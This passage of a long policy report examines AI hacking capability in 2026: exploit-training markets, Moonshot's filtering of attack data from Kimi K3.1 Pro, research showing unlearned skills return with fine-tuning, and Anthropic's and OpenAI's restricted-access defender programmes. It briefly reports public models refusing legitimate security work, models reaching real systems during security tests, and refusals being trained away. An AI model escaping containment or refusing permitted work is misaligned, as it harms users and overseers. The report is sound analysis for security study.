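Full exploits help defenders decide what to fix first, and they can persuade a sceptical maintainer that a flaw is serious. But some general models can already write such exploits. The case for extra exploit training therefore depends on evidence that it improves defence beyond what those models can do, and none of these studies provides that evidence.

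### Can developers keep the conditions?

A developer can restrict a model according to its skill only while it controls the model's files. The CTF-Dojo team promised to release its code openly, which is reasonable given that the model it trained solved seven of 40 professional puzzles. But others can apply the same method to much stronger open models, so the first model's skill is a poor guide to the risk of publishing the code.

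Isolation is also hard to guarantee. In 2026, models from several companies reached real systems during security tests, even though developers had strong reasons to contain them. Training hacking agents would take many more runs than testing them, which would create more chances for a mistake.

The idea of a defence-only model has a different problem, which is that a model learning to write defensive tests also learns part of the attack. Zhuo, Ding, Guo and Meng want hacking agents to produce regression tests, which check that a repaired flaw has not come back. For the photo-shrinking program with the caption flaw, a natural regression test is to upload a photograph with an overlong caption. The same upload is a proof of concept that works against anyone still running the old version.

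*Peer Pressure* suggests that detection can be separated from attack, since its defender is a separate model that only reviews code. Repair is harder to separate because checking a patch means attacking it. Restricting who can use a model that repairs code may therefore work better than trying to remove everything an attacker could use from it.

### A market in hacking practice

Companies now sell the practice tasks. In a press release on May 21, 2026, Bugcrowd (2026) announced a collection of RL environments for AI developers. The company says it has hundreds of thousands of these environments, made from real vulnerabilities in open-source software, and that "leading LLM providers" already use them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026), the technology came from Mayhem Security, which Bugcrowd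 had bought the previous November.

ExploitBench co-author David Brumley co-founded Mayhem and is now Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer. In its announcement of the benchmark, Bugcrowd connects it with the training product: "ExploitBench shows the ladder. Bugcrowd builds the curriculum to climb it." In the curriculum's five parts, models practise finding flaws, proving that an attacker can trigger them, taking control of the program, repairing it, and checking new code for vulnerabilities.

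Brumley argues in the press release that most AI security training stops too early, because models learn to find bugs but not to prove that the bugs are exploitable. A developer that uses the part of the curriculum about taking control is training a model to attack, even if it bought the whole curriculum to build a better defensive tool. That part is meant to take models beyond causing a crash, and it teaches the skill that an exploit benchmark measures.

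This makes exploit scores harder to interpret, because a model may score well through general capability or through practice on similar tasks. Testing it on new vulnerabilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, rules out memorised answers but not practice on other flaws in the same browser engine.

Sellers also have a reason to make the skill sound impressive. Bugcrowd announced that GPT-5.5 got past the V8 sandbox on about half of the vulnerabilities. Lee and Brumley report two of 41 in their paper, so Bugcrowd may have confused escaping the sandbox with the model's much better results inside it.

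Bugcrowd does not name its customers or the models they trained, so its statements are not evidence that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on exploits or that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on them. A customer might also have bought only the repair and code-checking tasks. But if Bugcrowd's account is accurate, some leading developers train models on security tasks, so the public can't assume that developers only test for these skills.

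## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing attack material from training

A developer worried about misuse can try to leave attack material out of a model's training. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot reported that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own exploit test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material left in.

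### What Moonshot took out

K3.1 Pro is an earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning (RL) across hundreds of kinds of task. As this training grew, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general mid-training data and to a set of security tasks in RL. Mid-training is a stage between a model's first broad training and its RL. Moonshot removed security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

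Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but that it had practised security tasks as part of a broad training mix. Anthropic's statement that it did not "explicitly train" Claude Mythos Preview to hack could describe a similar situation.

The removal Maier describes also came late, after K3's first broad training. K3 began the new training with whatever it had already learned about attacks, so the experiment measures the effect of leaving out later lessons and practice. A model that had never read about attacks might have lost much more.

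### A sixth of the gain

The test, called xdev-bench-hard, uses real vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and JavaScriptCore, a JavaScript engine. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint (Antipov, 2026, *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*). It must achieve arbitrary code execution and retrieve a secret string. It has three attempts and no strict limit on time or output length. The software's usual defences stay on.

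*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores in the first column of this table. The second column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
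| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The cuts reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. The simplest explanation is that most of the improvement came from the model getting better at programming, debugging and long tasks in general.

One comparison on one test can't establish that, partly because the test may be very small. All four scores are what a test of 21 tasks would produce, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the test could also have 42 tasks or another multiple of 21. If it has 21, the measured effect of the cuts is only two tasks, which could easily be luck.

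Allowing three attempts per task also makes the effect look smaller. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 90.5% would mean that the model succeeded in about 54% of single attempts, 81% would mean about 42%, and K3's 33.3% would mean about 13%. By that measure, the cuts removed more than a quarter of the gain. These figures are rough because real tasks differ in difficulty, but the estimate of "a sixth" depends on the scoring.

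We also can't credit all of the surviving skill to general coding, because Moonshot's filter may have missed security material inside ordinary code, such as a bug fix whose description explains how an attacker could have used the bug. K3 may also have been an unusually weak starting point. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects that accusation with K3's poor results on exploits. Fable's safeguards block offensive work, so its outputs would contain plenty of good programming and very few exploits. If the accusation is true, part of K3.1 Pro's gain could come from catching up on exploits, which K3's training had covered less well than programming.

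Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. When British and American government testers ran K3 on the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, it produced no full exploits, compared with 20 for the leading US models, but it solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test. NIST, the US standards agency, widened the margin of error on its estimate of K3's hacking skill because the estimate rested on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot's estimate of filtering's effect also rests on a single benchmark, which outsiders can't run.

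### What the cuts cost

Moonshot says it preserved the model's ordinary coding ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, it scored 61.2%, compared with about 56% for K3.

These results show that a filtered model can still program very well, but they compare the released model only with K3 and with rivals. To measure how the filtering affected its coding ability, Moonshot would have to compare the coding scores of the filtered and unfiltered versions.

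The effect on defensive work is even less clear. Antipov reports that Moonshot removed material about finding vulnerabilities as well as about attacking, and defenders need to find vulnerabilities too. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by helping more organisations check their own software, including old systems that are rarely reviewed. Removing the material probably made K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at those checks. Maier's account of the announcement includes no test of how well either version repairs flaws.

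### Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4.7

Six months earlier, Anthropic had tried something similar with a model whose weights it keeps private. Anthropic says in its April 2026 announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, meaning it tried to lower them without lowering the model's other abilities. The announcement doesn't explain the method.

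The table compares the result with those of the previous model, Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview. The figures come from Anthropic's system card, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. On the Firefox test, partial success means gaining some control without running the attacker's own code.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
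| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox: partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given |
| Firefox: working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7's hacking scores mostly stayed level while its programming improved a lot. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that it scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6. If models that get better at programming normally get better at hacking too, Anthropic's experiment is an obvious candidate for why Opus 4.7 mostly didn't.

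The evidence is weaker than Moonshot's, though, because Anthropic has published no scores for an Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment. Cybench was nearly saturated, so it could hardly have shown an improvement. The rate of partial success on Firefox also doubled, which would be odd if the model had become no better at hacking.

Opus 4.7 tended to stop early on ExploitGym, so it may also have lost persistence more than skill. If the training mainly taught it to stop early, someone who got it to keep trying might recover much of the difference.

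Later models suggest that leaving cyber tasks out of training may slow the growth of hacking skill but does not stop it. Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and found it roughly equal to Opus 4.7 at turning flaws in open-source programs into exploits. Neither model gained full control of any program in that test. Anthropic says it also avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but Opus 5 was far better at writing exploits.

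### Why hacking is hard to filter out

Controlled studies have had more success at removing knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues tested unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model. Unlearning cut a small open-weight model's score on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from 44% to about 28%, where guessing scores 25%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only one point. But the cybersecurity questions test knowledge of attacks, and a model that fails them might still be able to carry out an attack.

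O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch without text about biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about these threats than unfiltered models did, and performed as well on other subjects. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

That last result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to filter out hacking. An agent with web access can look up a technique it never learned. It can also work one out, which is why Zhuo, Ding, Guo and Meng, who argue for teaching agents to hack, expect filtering to fail. For example, the photo-shrinking program copies captions without checking their length. A model trained on how programs use memory can infer that a long caption will overwrite whatever comes next. With a debugger and a copy of the program, it can test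 one caption after another and use the crashes to work out an attack, without reading any article about attacks. Each test takes a few seconds. Someone trying to make a biological weapon can't test ideas nearly as easily, so missing knowledge is a bigger obstacle there.

K3.1 Pro's results fit this argument fairly well, since the model kept most of its gain. But the cuts appear to have made some difference, which suggests the model could not work out everything it needed. Complicated exploits use techniques that specialists took years to develop, and a model that has to rediscover them will fail more often.

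### Is a partial reduction worth having?

Moonshot's stated aim for K3.1 Pro, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not try to make the model harmless. Moonshot narrowly met its aim on its own test, where the released model scored slightly below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and the unfiltered version would have scored above it. By that measure, an attacker looking for the best free hacking model would gain little from K3.1 Pro. Maier adds that Moonshot ranks the model below closed models that had been public for at least three months.

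The comparison with closed models is less reassuring than it sounds, because their developers can block dangerous requests and close accounts. Moonshot promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by November 4. Once people have downloaded the weights, Moonshot can't recall them, and it can't block requests or cut off access when people run the model on their own machines. The UK's AI Security Institute has called the hacking skill of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

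The same fact is the best argument for partial reduction. Anyone with the weights can train away refusals and leave out the safety filters, so the only protection left is the model's lack of skill. A small reduction in a model that thousands of people can copy may prevent more harm than a large one in a model that few people can use.

K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3. If hacking skill grew evenly over that period, losing a sixth of the gain set the model back by about two weeks, or by a little under a month on the single-attempt figures. The benefit to defenders also depends on other developers doing the same, because one developer's restraint does little if another releases a stronger model the following month. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that in the institute's narrower hacking tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only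 4.3 months earlier.

Moonshot may have had reasons besides public safety. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The proposal could have made Moonshot keener to publicise the cuts, but it is very unlikely to have caused them, because the company must have filtered the training data well before then.

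### Can later training restore the skill?

When K3.1 Pro came out, Antipov noted that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot had removed, and that the company had offered no independent evidence that the reduction would last.

Research on other models suggests that the answer depends on how the developer removed the skill. Łucki, Wei and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), tested models treated with the unlearning method from *The WMDP Benchmark*. They recovered most of the models' dangerous abilities with a very small amount of further training, even on unrelated material. The unlearning had evidently hidden much of the knowledge without erasing it. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were trained on filtered data, resisted further training far better, through as many as 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (fragments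 of words) of text about biological threats.

K3.1 Pro probably falls between the two. Moonshot left the attack material out of the later training, so that training gave the model no suppressed skill to uncover. But the model may still have security knowledge from K3's first training, and further practice could build on it. In the CTF-Dojo project, training on a few hundred records of solved puzzles raised a much smaller model's score by about as much as Moonshot's cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's, although the models and tests are too different for a direct comparison.

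The model's size may be a bigger obstacle than the missing data. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at each step, while the largest CTF-Dojo model had 32 billion in total. Retraining a model that large takes a lot of expensive hardware, which rules out most petty criminals but not a government or a well-funded company.

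## Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber: giving the skill to defenders first

Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro because anyone would be able to download it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, so they could leave the hacking skill in and control who used it. OpenAI started a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April. Both were meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers got equally capable models.

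The main justification for building models that can hack is that defenders get the skill first. This only works if defenders fix the vulnerabilities the models find before the skill spreads.

### Glasswing's small circle

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. They could use it for defensive work, such as searching code for flaws or staging attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

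Anthropic gave access to only a small group because it had no safeguards it trusted to stop ordinary customers from misusing the model. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on, so that one fix would protect a large number of people. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

Anthropic itself also uses Claude to search open-source software for flaws. When Claude reports a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Some reports go to the maintainers unchecked, sometimes at their request. Anthropic normally keeps the details private for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

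### From 99% unpatched to 629 patches

At the launch, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched (Fortune, 2026). It had found most of them only weeks earlier, so the figure was little evidence of how well the project would work.

Anthropic (2026) publishes later counts for the open-source part of the work on a dashboard, last updated on November 2. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, recorded the dashboard's figures for reports and patches on May 22. The number of possible flaws for May comes from Anthropic's progress report of the same date, also titled *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026).

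| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Patched, as a share of all possible flaws | 0.4% | 1.7% |

About 98% of the possible flaws remained unpatched seven months after the launch, by the measure closest to the one Anthropic used then. This measure is harsh, because nobody has checked most of those flaws and some are surely false alarms. A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that have been patched, which has doubled but is still only about one in eight.

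In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most maintainers were still within the 90 days. By November, every report in the May count was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws in those first 1,596 reports, almost 970 would have remained open, apart from any that Anthropic had withdrawn or that maintainers had fixed without Anthropic noticing. The queue grew between the two dates because Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week.

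Some of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings but had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. Others had already reported some of the rest. Anthropic says it also has many confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

The other 3,225 reports went directly to maintainers, who had to check them themselves. By May, several maintainers had already told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reported findings were duplicates of its other findings. Some maintainers therefore probably spent time on the same flaw twice.

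Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic wanted the public to trust figures it would not support with details. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a hash for each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders confirm later that a description hasn't changed. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed when the dashboard showed 421. Most of the reported flaws were unfixed by either count. Garrity has a business interest in the subject because he works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check the counts.

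Garrity also found that, among flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Headline counts of serious flaws based on Claude's own ratings are therefore probably much too high. Anthropic's May figures also suggest this, since reviewers confirmed only 1,094 of the 1,752 flaws that Claude had rated high or critical as that serious.

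### Owners fix faster than volunteers

The results look much better when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose systems handle a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own software, 400 of them of high or critical severity. A release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

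Glasswing's partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May. Anthropic's report does not give the number they had fixed, so this figure, the largest associated with the project, is weak evidence of its benefit.

Claude Security, a public product, searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as the open-source programme had recorded after seven months. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

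So the shortage is mainly of people who can check a report, write a fix and release it. Glasswing's initial budget of up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in donations was not well suited to that shortage. Anthropic later said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them and getting patches installed.

### Trusted Access: checking the user

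Defenders and attackers often ask AI models for the same thing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the program's owner or from someone planning to attack it. Safety filters that block such requests hinder both, so OpenAI decided to check who was asking and relax the filters for people it trusted. It also set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work.

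Individuals can apply by verifying their identity with OpenAI, and companies can request access for a whole team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April, OpenAI announced it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By August, besides identity checks, the program had added account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations. From September 1, individual users needed a hardware security key, a device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

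OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three levels of access worked in May. OpenAI asked for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. With Trusted Access, the same model built a vulnerable test server and an exploit that worked on it. When OpenAI then asked it to run the exploit against a live website, it refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specially trained version, wrote the attack.

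A professional tester with the website owner's permission could legitimately make that last request, but a criminal could make it in exactly the same words. OpenAI can use an identity check to establish who the user is, but not whether the target's owner has agreed. It acknowledges that it needs better ways to confirm which systems users are targeting and whether their work is authorised. Until it has them, it depends on monitoring and on users having something to lose if it catches them.

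Monitoring requires OpenAI to see what users do. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) therefore warns that OpenAI may limit use of its more permissive models by customers whose data it does not keep or who reach the models through another company's platform.

### Fewer refusals or more skill?

OpenAI's special cyber models may refuse less security work than its ordinary ones, and they may also be better at it. Permissive fine-tuning reduces refusals. Suppose a model can already write an exploit for the photo-shrinking program but declines to. If OpenAI rewards it for agreeing, its success rate on that task may rise from zero to 60%, though it has learned nothing new about memory or captions. Training it to write exploits could raise the rate further by teaching it techniques it lacked.

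The table shows what OpenAI has said about each version.

| Model | Date (2026) | What OpenAI says about its training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | More permissive, with "additional cyber capabilities" |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | May | Mainly more permissive; not meant to be significantly more skilled |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, update | June | More permissive and more capable |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | Fewer refusals, and better at finding zero-days and developing chains of exploits |
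| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Trained to find vulnerabilities and confirm that they are exploitable |

OpenAI's April description of GPT-5.4-Cyber leaves unclear whether the training added new skills or only removed refusals. OpenAI called the model "cyber-permissive", but also said it had fine-tuned the model for additional capabilities, such as analysing compiled software without the source code. A user whose old model refused such work would see a new capability even if the training had only removed the refusal. OpenAI's announcement gives no test scores that would show which happened.

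The May preview is the clearest case of permissive training. OpenAI did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test, and continued to recommend the ordinary model to most defenders. The June update was slightly more skilled, reproducing 85.6% of the known flaws in CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). CyberMaterial reports that the May preview scored 81.8%. If both are right, the preview scored the same as the ordinary model, as expected if its training only removed refusals and the ordinary model did not refuse the test's tasks.

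By August, OpenAI was openly training a model in offensive skills. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says GPT-5.6-Cyber is trained to improve at several specialised tasks, including exploit development. The Blue level of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme, gives approved defenders the general models with the safety filters removed. The Red level gives a smaller group the specially trained models.

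GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of requests for advanced attack work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on, completed 2% even at the Blue level, because it still had the refusals it had learned in training. That is an enormous difference in willingness, but the differences in skill were mixed:

- GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of proving how much damage new flaws could do.
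- Sol did better on ExploitBench under the usual limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when both models had 600.
- Sol also did better at finding flaws and writing useful reports about them. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

The last result is awkward for a model meant for defenders, because maintainers are short of time and often need a clear report more than anything else.

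On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of GPT-6 Astra, to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI gave it a Critical rating for hacking risk, as it had Astra. The model wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026)). This comparison can't show how much the special training contributed, because GPT-6 Cyber also has a newer and better base model.

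Comparisons with Astra are more useful. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber exploited 40.3% of flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, while Astra exploited 32%. The difference suggests that special training added a moderate amount of skill, although refusals could have lowered Astra's score. On another test, which uses flaws in GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Astra refused all of them, even with Blue access, so its score of zero doesn't measure its skill.

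OpenAI's descriptions show that at least one leading developer trains models to write exploits. This weakens the charge of hypocrisy against OpenAI, since it has disclosed both the training and its reasons. But the charge that OpenAI is making its own warnings come true becomes harder to answer, because the company can no longer describe all of its models' hacking skill as a side effect of progress in coding.

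### A small circle or a wide one

In April the two companies' policies looked like opposites. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as focusing less on limiting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them. OpenAI argued that no company should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective checks that both small and large organisations could pass, and it pointed out that capable models from other developers, including open-weight ones, would soon be available to everyone.

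Anthropic gave more weight to the worst case. If a stranger misuses a model that can break into most operating systems, closing the account afterwards doesn't undo the damage. About 50 known organisations are far easier to watch than thousands of individuals, and these organisations could fix software that nearly everyone uses.

Each argument is strongest for a different kind of model. A model only a few months ahead of the free alternatives gives criminals little extra help, so withholding it prevents little harm and deprives thousands of honest defenders of a useful tool. When a model has a large lead, the harm prevented by restricting it outweighs the loss to defenders. The companies' later choices fit this quite well. OpenAI gave its general models to many approved defenders, but CyberMaterial reports that the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber went to only about 30 partners. In October, Anthropic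 widened its own scheme into a Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. Security teams can apply for these levels, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

Commercial interest could also explain both policies. Limiting access to a small, prestigious group is good publicity, as critics of Glasswing have said, and offering it widely brings in customers. We can't infer from either motive whether the flaws get fixed.

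### What defenders have gained

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) tracks Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of software flaws. The catalogue gained 1,718 entries rated high or critical in October 2025 and 8,492 in October 2026, almost five times as many.

Epoch AI found a similar rise among 21 major software makers and open-source projects, whose reports are more reliable. Before the announcement of Mythos Preview, the most serious flaws they had published in a single month was about 490. They published about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July.

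Large software companies usually publish an entry when they release the fix, so the second set of figures probably reflects a lot of repair work. But the data count all disclosed flaws, whether or not users have installed the fixes. Some of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws, or from changes in how organisations report them. The full catalogue was also growing before Glasswing began. It gained 2,926 serious entries in March 2026, more than in April. Epoch AI notes that early use of Mythos Preview may have contributed to the March figure.

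OpenAI said in April that Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 high and critical vulnerabilities. In November it reported that GPT-6 Cyber had produced evidence for 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes soon after getting the reports. Severity ratings from the software's maintainer are more convincing than a model's own.

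Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview in the spring, and GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 serious ones in the autumn. Some may have been in new code. But if many were old, one thorough search by a strong model does not make a large program safe, and defenders will have to repeat the work each time a better model appears.

A fix also counts as a benefit only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. There is some evidence that attackers would. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were evidently finding the same ones, and attackers with comparable models presumably would too.

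Maintainers have had different experiences with Mythos Preview. Only one of its five findings in curl was a real vulnerability, a modest benefit for the time spent checking them. Mozilla, which has paid security staff, got far more out of the model.

No one has measured how many break-ins these fixes prevented. Epoch AI judged in July that the strongest models had so far mainly helped security, but it expected many more serious attacks if hacking skill became widely available. The attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November relied on familiar weaknesses, and finding thousands of new flaws does little to prevent such attacks. Glasswing did not lead organisations that had neglected basic updates in 2025 to start installing them.

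### When a fix helps the attacker

Publishing a fix can increase the risk to anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose the maintainers of the photo-shrinking program release a new version that checks the caption's length. An attacker can compare the two versions and see that the old one lacked this check. Every server still running the old version then becomes easier to attack.

ExploitBench comes close to testing this skill, because it gives the model the maintainers' fix. GPT-6 Astra eventually turned all 41 of the benchmark's fixes into working exploits. Anthropic can keep its own description of a flaw private for 45 days after a patch, but in open-source software the patch itself is public.

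In its May report, Anthropic calls the present an "interim period" with new risks, because models find flaws faster than people fix them. Anthropic says models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of developing an exploit, which makes every delay in installing a patch more dangerous. It advises developers to release security fixes sooner and organisations to test and install them faster. It also recommends measures that work even when a patch is late, such as stronger log-in checks and good records of network activity.

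Organisations can't realistically install every update at once. October's 8,492 serious entries come to about 270 a day, and although no organisation uses all the affected software, a large one uses much of it. A bad update can also stop a hospital's computers as effectively as an attack can.

In July 2024, a faulty update to security software from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The crash shows why organisations want time to test an update before they install it everywhere. The update had nothing to do with flaws found by AI, though, and one case doesn't show that faster patching does more harm than good.

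### Who is left out and who might get in

Restricted access may be least likely to reach the people who most need help. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that it protects companies with large budgets, while independent maintainers only receive the reports those companies' tools produce. A maintainer who works alone in the evenings may look after code used in thousands of commercial products.

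Both companies have tried to address this shortage. Anthropic lets open-source maintainers apply for access to its models. OpenAI says its free security scanning has reached more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it helps fund Patch the Planet, which supports maintainers in handling flaws that AI tools find. Patch the Planet addresses the shortage most directly because it offers help with repairs as well as more reports.

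Defenders outside the schemes can still use the public models, but those often refuse to help. Many security workers were facing high refusal rates by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and Hugging Face had the same trouble that summer. An attacker with an open-weight model can train the refusals away. A safeguard that annoys honest users and doesn't affect the best-equipped criminals is worthwhile only if the public model is clearly better than anything those criminals can run themselves.

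Wider access, however, gives attackers more ways to get in. They could steal a defender's account, bribe an employee or set up a convincing security company. The website Daily AI Bites said that a group on Discord, a chat service, had gained access to Mythos Preview, and quoted Anthropic as finding "no evidence of malicious use". Daily AI Bites is a weak source and was unsure how the group got in, so the episode shows at most that limiting access to a small group does not guarantee security.

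The lists of unfixed flaws may be almost as valuable to a thief as the models. Anthropic had 37,966 possible flaws on record in November and had told maintainers about only 5,087. An attacker who stole the full list would only need a model that can exploit vulnerabilities, not one that can find them. Reporting flaws faster would make the list less valuable to steal, but it would also put more pressure on the maintainers who have asked for fewer reports.

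### Did defenders need exploits?

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it take overlapping skills, but the evidence from these schemes doesn't support O'Shei's claim that they take exactly the same reasoning. If they did, nobody could build a good defensive model without building one that can also attack.

Customers patched those 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7. Anthropic had tried to reduce that model's hacking ability, and the model almost never produced a working exploit on Anthropic's Firefox test. Codex Security's 3,000 fixes came before OpenAI widely released any of its specially trained cyber models. Anthropic says many public models can find large numbers of flaws, even though they are worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained to write exploits, did worse than its general counterpart on a test of finding and reporting flaws.

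Mozilla's experience points the other way, since Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many Firefox flaws as Opus 4.6 did. But Mythos Preview was better at nearly everything, including reading code, so this result doesn't show that exploit skill was the reason.

Exploits were more useful for deciding what to fix first. GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than people had thought. OpenAI gave Linux developers 304 critical findings with suggested repairs, a much more manageable number than 1,724 reproduced flaws. Working exploits could also correct the inflated severity ratings that Garrity found in Glasswing's reports, because maintainers can see what an attacker would gain.

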